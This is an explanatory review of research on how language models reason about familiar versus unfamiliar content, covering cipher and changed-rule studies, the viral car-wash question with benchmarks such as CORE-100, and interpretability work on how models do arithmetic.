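The formula on the left of the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row, on sorting numbers, is a control. The web text mentioned alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentioned the two ways of sorting numbers about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, so its trouble with reverse alphabetical order was not a general trouble with sorting backwards.

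The researchers tested the effect of the answer's probability with sentences from a news service, versions with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and shuffled versions of those. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most likely sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the least likely. When asked to reverse the word order, it scored 97% on the most likely sentences and 53% on the least likely.

The errors also went in the predicted direction. When the researchers changed single words in the news sentences to unlikely words with similar spelling, such as "otters" for "others", both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 had hardly learned a shift of 10, and its answers for that shift often had nothing to do with the message. One was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula predicts such answers when the first factor carries almost no information.

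These results are dated, because they concern models from 2023 that answered without writing out any steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a September 2024 preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1's accuracy on ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, rising from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

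For o1, the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, partly because the tests had become too easy. The gap returned when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 equally well when the answers were likely sentences, but did better with 13 when the answers were unlikely.

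OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length. For ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even where accuracy was nearly identical (100% and 99.9% for acronyms). It used about the same number for both versions of the other three tasks. So on some tasks, rare content made o1 generate more text without making it much less accurate. McCoy and colleagues point out that a chain of thought is also text that the model generates, so the bias towards likely text may affect the steps as well as the answer.

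### Changed rules and unfamiliar names

Another way to create a rare task is to change one rule of a common one. Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and other models of the time in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one task, models had to execute Python code as if list positions started at 1 instead of Python's usual 0. In another, they had to add in base 9, where the columns stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, so 48 + 37 is 86 instead of 85. The models reliably did worse under the changed rules.

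A wrong answer could mean that a model did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues tested its understanding separately. A model that knows the number after 8 in base 9 is written 10, for instance, but still answers 85 has understood the rule and failed to apply it. Even so, the two tasks are not equally difficult, since most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9.

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, separated the effect of an unfamiliar name from that of an unfamiliar rule, using logical operators, which take two true-or-false values and return one. Four were standard operators, such as AND and OR. Four had less common rules and invented names; BLIF, for example, gives "true" only when the first value is true and the second is false. A ninth, ZENT, was the standard operator XOR (true when exactly one value is true) under an invented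 name. Every prompt fully defined the operator, and the models had to apply it several times in a row.

With five applications, GPT-4o scored 99.5% on both the standard and the invented operators. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.5% and 98.5%, and o3-mini scored 100% on both. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell from 100% to 94%, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 98.5% to 87.5%. No model did significantly worse on ZENT than on XOR. When Llama had to apply an operator eight or nine times, it scored about 94% on the standard operators and 66% on the invented ones, but at least 92% on ZENT. Llama's difficulty was therefore with the unfamiliar rules, not the unfamiliar names.

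Much of the accuracy gap depended on whether GPT-4o wrote out its steps. With two applications, it usually answered in a few tokens and scored 81% on the standard operators and 69% on the invented ones. From three applications on, it worked through the invented operators step by step, and the gap closed. At five, it used an average of 343 tokens on the invented operators and 141 on the standard ones, with the same accuracy. o1 similarly did extra work on rare tasks. A familiar name could also lower accuracy. With two applications, GPT-4o answered every XOR question in a single token and got 62% right, compared with 82% for the same operator under the name ZENT.

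In some of the errors, a familiar rule replaced an unfamiliar one. With two applications, Claude Sonnet 4 made 14 mistakes on DREM, which gives "true" when the two values match, and all 14 answers were what AND would have given.

Much larger gaps appear in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 on the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any of the obscure languages was GPT-5.4's 11.2%, or nine problems, in Befunge-98, after up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

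These languages are rare. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, lists 684,596 projects tagged as Python and 11 tagged as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. But their inventors also made them awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. Brainfuck has only eight commands, so even a short task needs a long and fragile program. The claim is about tasks that are equally difficult for people, but people would also find these tasks harder than the same tasks in Python. The scores also don't follow rarity within the group. The best score was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98, although Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many projects.

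The benchmark also does not measure everything current systems can do. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports how coding agents, which can run programs as they work, handled the same problems in four of the five languages. The agents adapted by writing programs that generate programs. Writing Python code that produces Brainfuck code, for example, makes much of an unfamiliar task familiar.

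### Real documents with invented names

In all these experiments, the familiar and unfamiliar tasks differ in their rules or in the text of the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only its subject matter. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article, replacing the real names, numbers and dates with invented ones.

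The replacements had to leave the logic intact. If an article gave a total of 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new figures also had to add up. Dates had to stay in the same order, and lifespans had to be realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, the replacement rules and the invented names. Fifteen people checked the questions and rules and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. The researchers also searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented names did not already exist.

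The questions require a fact stated in the text, a calculation, a comparison of dates or some other inference. Replacing a real name with an invented one changes the answer to some questions, such as who commanded a mission. Other answers, such as whether the first flight came before the second, stay the same because the order of the dates does. A third group is about information the document does not contain, so the model should decline to answer.

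The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma 4 26B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B. On reasoning questions whose answers change, all nine did significantly worse with the fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. On reasoning questions whose answers stay the same, the results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse.

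Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points of accuracy on questions whose answers changed and 1.7 on questions whose answers stayed the same, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The documents were equally fictitious in both cases, so if unfamiliar names and numbers only made the text harder to follow, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from having to produce an unfamiliar answer. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, since an invented name is very unlikely text.

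There are other possible reasons. With the real documents, a model can check the text against what it learned in training, which it can't do when the answer is invented. The two groups also contain different questions, and one may be more sensitive to any change. A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. The pattern also isn't the same for every model. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 7.8 points on the first group and 6.0 on the second.

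Familiar content helps these models, but usually not by letting them recall a stored answer. If models skipped the reasoning and relied on recall, their wrong answers about the fictitious documents should often be the true answers about the real ones. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions were of this kind. Replacing every name might have removed whatever would trigger the memory, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four of the models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed. The rate was still between about 2% and 3%.

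More reasoning did not remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap over all questions was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at both medium and high. On reasoning questions, OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes a chain of thought, was 15.0 points more accurate than the Instruct version on the real documents and 12.6 points more accurate on the fictitious ones, so its gap was larger. With the logical operators, by contrast, writing out the steps eliminated GPT-4o's gap. The operators came with complete definitions of a few lines, whereas these questions require a model to find the relevant facts in a long passage before using them.

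One result counts against explaining the difference by frequency alone. OLMo 3's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often the names in each document appeared in it. Replacing the names with invented ones did not cause a clearly larger drop in performance for documents with more frequent names (correlation −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero). However, all the articles were about famous subjects, so the study compared common names only with very common ones. It also averaged frequency over all the names in a document, which is a rough measure of familiarity.

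The overall effect is also modest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 95.7% of all questions right for the real documents and 92.3% for the fictitious ones, including questions the models should decline to answer. That is a drop of 3.4 percentage points, although the error rate was nearly 1.8 times as high for the fictitious documents.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Looking for the training documents behind a model's answers is a more direct way to find out what it relies on. Ruis and colleagues did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a given document had been given more or less weight in training.

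The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer. Those for simple mathematical problems rarely did, and tended instead to show a procedure, such as a formula or code for the same type of calculation. Documents that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence the answers to others that needed the same method with different numbers.

This is evidence against the idea that models reason by retrieving stored answers, and it agrees with how seldom the MemoReason models gave the real-world answer. It doesn't contradict the effect of task frequency. A model that learns procedures from documents that demonstrate them will learn a procedure badly if few documents demonstrate it. It therefore matters what counts as one procedure. To a person, decoding a shift of 2 and decoding a shift of 3 are the same procedure with a different number. GPT-4 scored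 2% on a shift of 2 and 76% on a shift of 3, so it had not learned a general method that it could use without writing out the steps.

### People and familiar content

People also reason better about familiar things. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose wrongly. But when the cards show drinks and ages, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most get it right, although the logic is the same. Dasgupta and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found similar content effects in language models.

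A gap between familiar and unfamiliar content therefore does not show that a model lacks general reasoning, because the same argument would show that people lack it too. This objection also weakens the base 9 result, since people find the familiar version easier as well. It has less force against the cipher results, because someone who can decode a shift of 3 with pencil and paper can also decode a shift of 2, and would be very unlikely to write down a line from Hamlet instead. But the GPT-4 of 2023 had to answer without writing out its steps, and o1, which could write them out, came much closer to what one would expect of a person.

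Answering the objection requires giving people and models the same questions. *MemoReason* has no scores for people, so nobody knows whether people would also lose a few points on invented names. Fascendini and colleagues compared people and models on riddles, and found that removing the trick helped people but hurt the models. Human content effects therefore cannot explain the gap for the nine models without extended thinking.

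## When an obvious cue outweighs an unstated condition

A language model can also go wrong on a question made entirely of familiar parts. In one that spread across social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive because the car has to be there, but the question doesn't state this condition. On most errands, such a short distance is a good reason to walk, so it acts as a shortcut that can lead a model to the wrong answer.

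Papers usually trace the car wash question to a Mastodon post of 15 February, whose author had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral and was told to walk by all four. But it was already circulating by 13 February, when 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported that a screenshot from X had gone viral. In the screenshot, ChatGPT recommended walking partly because the drive might dirty the car. A Taiwanese influencer who repeated the question got "walk" from ChatGPT and "drive" from Gemini.

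In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right.

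Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to where the car was. Perplexity's Sonar first chose to drive because walking burns calories, which have to come from food whose production pollutes. In the ten later runs, it wrote the same argument but chose to walk. Counting right answers therefore can't show whether a model takes the condition into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, instead removed the condition and checked whether the answer changed.

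### How the answer changes with distance

Their first experiment used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3 in four sizes, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Running the models themselves let the researchers read off the exact probability of each answer. From these they calculated a score:

s = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score means that the model gives walking a higher probability than driving, and a negative score means the reverse. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 for walking. The models had to answer immediately, so the scores do not show how they would answer after writing out a chain of thought.

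With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking on all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, where 13.8 means odds of about a million to one in favour of walking. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six wordings, with an average of −2.4. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Across all three errands, the six models were right on 9 of 108 prompts, and GPT-OSS-120B was right on 16 of 18.

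Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same question about getting coffee, where the car doesn't have to be at the destination, so the right answer depends on distance.

If a model applied the condition as a rule, its score for the coffee errand would fall from positive to negative as the distance grew. Its score for the car wash would stay at the same negative value, because driving is right whether the car wash is 10 metres or 100 kilometres away.

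In all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the coffee score. The condition lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, first distance favouring driving | Car wash, first distance favouring driving | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
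| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none up to 100 km | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

Qwen3-32B's preference for walking scored +8.4 when the errand was getting coffee 10 metres away. When the errand required the car, the score fell by 3.5 to +4.9, so the model still preferred walking. Only at 2 kilometres was that preference weak enough for the reduction to change the answer. The need for the car did affect the model's choice, but as one consideration added to distance.

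GPT-OSS-120B reached the right answer by the same kind of sum. It scored only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a deduction of 3.0 lowered the score to −2.1. That deduction is slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B's, and GPT-OSS-120B would also have recommended walking if it had started from +8.4.

A large enough deduction can make a model choose correctly across the whole range of values even if it is not following a rule. Li and colleagues found this when they varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, and the distance someone had to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes, but most models chose correctly at every value.

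"Roughly constant" fits the small models less well. Qwen3-4B's deduction was 13.9 at 10 metres but averaged 10.1 over all distances. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the car-wash and coffee curves are also weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The car-wash score changed sign in six of the models, somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, which is better evidence against a rule.

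GPT-OSS-120B is a less clear case because its car-wash score never changed sign. A model that followed the rule 85% of the time and otherwise went by distance would also score about −2.1 at 10 metres and have a downward-sloping curve. But on the tyre question, GPT-OSS-120B slightly preferred walking at 10 metres and switched to driving only at 100 metres. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to give a reason, it chose to drive in one of ten runs.

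### Testing each question with and without the condition

Most commercial models return text without the exact probabilities, so Li and colleagues also wrote tests that need only the model's answer. The first, HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark), has 500 prompts about everyday choices, which they gave to 14 models. The unstated condition can be that an object must be present, as in the car wash example, that the chosen method must be able to do the job (a person can't carry a sofa home on foot), that a precondition must hold, that a shop must offer the service, or that the shop must be open.

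When a condition applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They were right on 61.5% of the questions where an object had to be present, but 82% to 93% in each of the other groups. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue and 84.3% with the weakest.

On rewritten questions where the condition no longer applied, average accuracy was only 73.9%. Some models may therefore have answered the original questions correctly because they favoured the cautious option rather than because they noticed the condition. The HOB results cannot establish whether this happened, because the rewritten questions differ from the originals by about ten words on average, which changes more than the condition.

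The second test, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one scenario, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", since a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. Every scenario offers one action that satisfies the condition, like driving to the car wash, and one that follows the cue, like walking there. Human raters had to prefer the first action when the condition applied and the second when it did not.

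Selectivity measures how much the condition changes a model's choices:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is how often the model chooses the driving-type action when the condition applies, and pR is how often it chooses that action after the edit removes the condition. A perfect model has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0. Ordinary accuracy counts only the questions where the condition applies, so it equals pA, which is 100% for this model.

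In July 2026, Li and colleagues gave CORE-100 to ten models, seven times per question. These are six of the ten, with the human raters and the imaginary model that always drives:

| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
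| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Always "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest ordinary accuracy of the ten models but came fourth in selectivity, because it often acted on a condition that was no longer there.

Accuracy averaged over both versions is (1 + S)/2. Ordinary accuracy exceeds this average by half the difference between the two error rates:

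pA − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

GPT-5.4 missed a real condition 8.4% of the time and applied an absent one 30.6% of the time. Its ordinary accuracy, which counts only the missed conditions as errors, was 91.6%, but its accuracy across the versions with and without the condition was 80.5%. All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy was too favourable to all of them.

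Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the original condition, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. When the instructions omitted the condition, it graded every answer correctly.

### Missing a condition and applying one that is absent

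The models missed conditions mainly when an object had to be present. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 0.73 in these scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 in the other groups. GPT-5.4 was correct in 47% of its answers to these scenarios and in 100% of the rest. In a scenario about whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose to drive 46% of the time on average.

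Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. This is true of GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every presence question correctly. The comparison between groups was also not planned in advance, and it rests on 16 presence scenarios.

The opposite error did not depend on the type of condition. Averaged over the models, pR lay between 0.19 and 0.28 in all five groups. Claude Opus 4.6 made this error in 19 scenarios, usually choosing the driving-type action in both versions, but it never missed a condition that applied. The error resembles what Fascendini and colleagues saw with altered riddles, where models still answered as if there were a trick after the researchers had removed it. CORE-100 does not distinguish this tendency from a habit of choosing the safer option.

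Benchmarks that contain only trick questions cannot detect this second error. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 such questions. The models averaged 40% on the five that require an object to be present, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. A model that always chose to drive would have done well on that question.

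Tang's explanation is that models have learned from many examples that people walk to nearby places, and that this pattern outweighs even their knowledge that the car has to be there. The distance curves fit this explanation but do not test it, because neither Tang nor Li and colleagues measured how often advice to walk to nearby places appears in training text.

### Whether prompts can fix it

If a model has learned that a car wash needs a car but does not use the fact, a different prompt might help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) changed the distance to 100 metres and tried several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. With no added instructions, the model never recommended driving. It recommended driving 6 times when given background facts, including that the user's car was parked in her driveway, and 17 times when instructed to set out the situation,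 the task, the action and the result before concluding.

The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and as a trip for the person in the three wrong ones. A model generates each word from the text so far, so once it has written that the car must get there, the condition is part of that text. But Jo asked only the original question, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions made the model more selective or just more likely to recommend driving.

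In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions alone, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the instructions inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 with another. The long prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics. One reply recommended walking, then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there. Jo concludes that the model committed to an answer before it reasoned. This is plausible, but the long prompt differed in many other ways, and Jo did not test removing only the instruction to lead with specifics.

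Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of the CORE-100 questions, and recorded their analysis plan before running the comparisons. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions the goal requires, and the third to break the goal into separate steps or resources. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one of the twelve showed an improvement. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.041.

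Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions left pA almost unchanged but raised pR by 0.049, so the model became less selective. A fourth prompt, outside the twelve, asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model now often acted on the condition even when it did not apply.

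The format of the test may explain part of this. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that does no hidden reasoning may have had to answer before it could list any conditions. Jo suspects that this order causes the failures. On HOB, where models replied freely, listing the conditions did help GPT-5.4. The share of questions it got right in all ten attempts rose from 71.8% to 82.4% when a condition applied and from 58.9% to 70.9% when it did not. For Llama 4 Scout, the same prompt lowered the share from 66.9% to 57.0% when a condition applied and raised it from 28.4% to 58.2% when it did not. Its overall score rose even though it became worse at noticing conditions.

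### Salience bias

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (July 2026) use the term salience bias for the tendency to act on prominent but irrelevant details and overlook what a task requires. They tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan.

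The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models passed fewer than 30%. The models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers, which is consistent with the effect of stronger cues in HOB.

These rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues tried each candidate request on a strong model, rewrote those it handled well, and kept versions that produced failures. The benchmark also contains only impossible requests, so a model that objected to everything would do very well on it. A short instruction to check feasibility first substantially raised the pass rate in the two models the researchers tried, but this benchmark cannot show whether those models also began to reject reasonable requests.

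Many failures came after the model had recognised the problem. GLM-5.1 recognised it but went along with the request anyway on 44.0% of the items, and passed 27.1%. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models answered more than 90% correctly. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but the wording of the task suppresses it. That conclusion is almost guaranteed for these cases, because the researchers had selected replies that already showed awareness of the problem. The result provides little evidence about replies that never mentioned it.

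DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 14.4% of the impossible requests, although it was the most selective model on CORE-100. GPT-5.4, near the bottom on CORE-100, passed 41.2%. Choosing the better of two possible actions may depend on different tendencies from telling a user that their plan cannot work.

CORE-100 checks more cleanly whether models have the knowledge. A third version of each question states the condition, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and a fourth instead adds an irrelevant remark of the same length, for example about the couch's fabric. The irrelevant remark barely changed accuracy. When the condition was stated, GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% and Llama 4 Scout 96.7%, so even the models that did worst on the original questions usually took it into account.

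### Objections

Some critics blame the wording of the car-wash question. Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata ask it to 10,000 people, who saw two buttons and no further context, and only 71.5% chose to drive. GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, did about as well. But if ambiguity caused the models' wrong answers, those answers might be expected to mention another reading, such as that the car is already at the car wash. In Jo's first study, about 70% of the wrong answers discussed only the distance. A reply quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* compares walking with the time it takes to start the car and find a parking spot.

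CORE-100 deals with ambiguity by leaving out disputed scenarios. At least four of five raters had to agree on the right action in every version, and 41 of the 141 candidates did not make it into the test. One rejected candidate, which failed the raters' checks even after a rewrite, has the same identification number as HOB's famous car-wash question. Li and colleagues do not say which check it failed, but the car-wash question may be less clear-cut than the scenarios that replaced it.

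The forced choice between two options does not explain the failure either. Jo let Claude Sonnet 4.5 reply freely, and without added instructions it still recommended walking every time. HOB also allowed free replies, and its presence questions were the hardest group for 12 of the 14 models. A forced choice may still affect the error rates, since it prevents a model from asking where the car is.

Models may also have learned the answer from the publicity. GPT-5.2 never chose to drive in Wunderlich's ten runs but did in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, though this was a single vote and its cause is unknown. In another Opper poll, one reply defended driving partly by noting that top models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. Right answers to the original question are therefore weaker evidence than they were in February 2026. Selectivity is less affected, because a model that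 has merely learned to answer "drive" will also do so when the car isn't needed.

The human score on CORE-100 is probably too high. Li and colleagues calculated it from the same ratings they had used to select the scenarios, and that selection had already removed the questions people disagreed on. Even so, the confidence intervals of the top four models include the human score of 0.867. The claim that nine of ten models are less selective than people is therefore well supported for the lower-ranked models, such as GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, but not for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6.

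None of these studies includes the newest models. Real Python lists GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon with release dates in October and November 2026, months after the last test. Their results are hard to predict because later releases do not always do better on these questions. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-5's answer was to drive seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never gave that answer.

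## What the network computes when it answers

The car-wash curves suggest that models add considerations together, but a network that applied a rule most of the time could produce a similar curve. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the computation inside the network. The study of these internal computations is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Finding the parts that matter

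Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each containing thousands of neurons, work on one token at a time. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron affects later layers.

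Activation patching tests whether one of these parts helps to cause an answer. Suppose a model completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. Researchers also run it on "21 + 17 =", which gives 38, and record each part's output. They then run the first prompt again, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP with its recorded output from the second. If 158 becomes much less likely, or 38 much more likely, that part helps to cause the answer.

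The parts that matter for a task form a circuit. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything else, usually by fixing it at its average value over many prompts. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Each term is the model's score for the correct answer, so a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Researchers also use probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity, such as a running total, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

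### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods on four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. The most detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it receives 226 as one symbol rather than three digits.

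The circuit in Llama3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six attention heads, and multiplication needed 20. Three heads copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the last token. The first MLP had already marked each number with simple properties, such as being above 100 or ending in 8. MLPs in the second half of the network then built up the answer, using about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each layer.

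Each of these neurons acts like a rule with a condition and an effect. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. It responds to a whole band of pairs, such as 226 and 68 or 230 and 70, so it does not need to calculate the result first. A neuron used in addition responds to sums between about 240 and 270, and the ten numbers it raises most are 250 to 259. Others respond to remainders, to a digit in a particular place or to two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

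Here is a simplified example of how such rules could produce 158. The range rule is the real neuron for subtraction, and the other two are of kinds Nikankin and colleagues found. Each rule gives one point to every number it favours.

| Rule | 155 | 158 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
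| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 gets three points, so it becomes the answer, although none of the rules carries out the subtraction. If the last-digit rule failed, 158 would tie with 155. The real model has many more rules and gives them different weights, so it can often still answer correctly when one fails.

To test whether the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29%, from about 95%, on prompts that met the rule's condition, and dropped less on other prompts. Switching off the neurons for several rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

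Together, the rules work well. For numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions and 84% of multiplications right. On the prompts it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total than on prompts it got right, because some failed to fire when they should have or added too little support. A lack of applicable rules was not the cause, since the prompts it got wrong had slightly more of them on average.

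Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It differs from memorisation because one range rule covers thousands of different problems. It also differs from the addition that children learn, which uses the same few steps for numbers of any length. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to a result of 4,167. This fits the idea that models are reliable within the range their training covered and unpredictable beyond it, although the study did not test larger numbers.

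The result may depend on how these models read numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that column addition relies on separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. They also defined the kinds of rule themselves after looking at many neurons, and someone looking for separate rules could mistake a more general computation for a set of them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

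*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Because one neuron often has several unrelated roles, the researchers, at Anthropic, built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph then shows how these features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. Since the graph describes the replacement, the researchers checked it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

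For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

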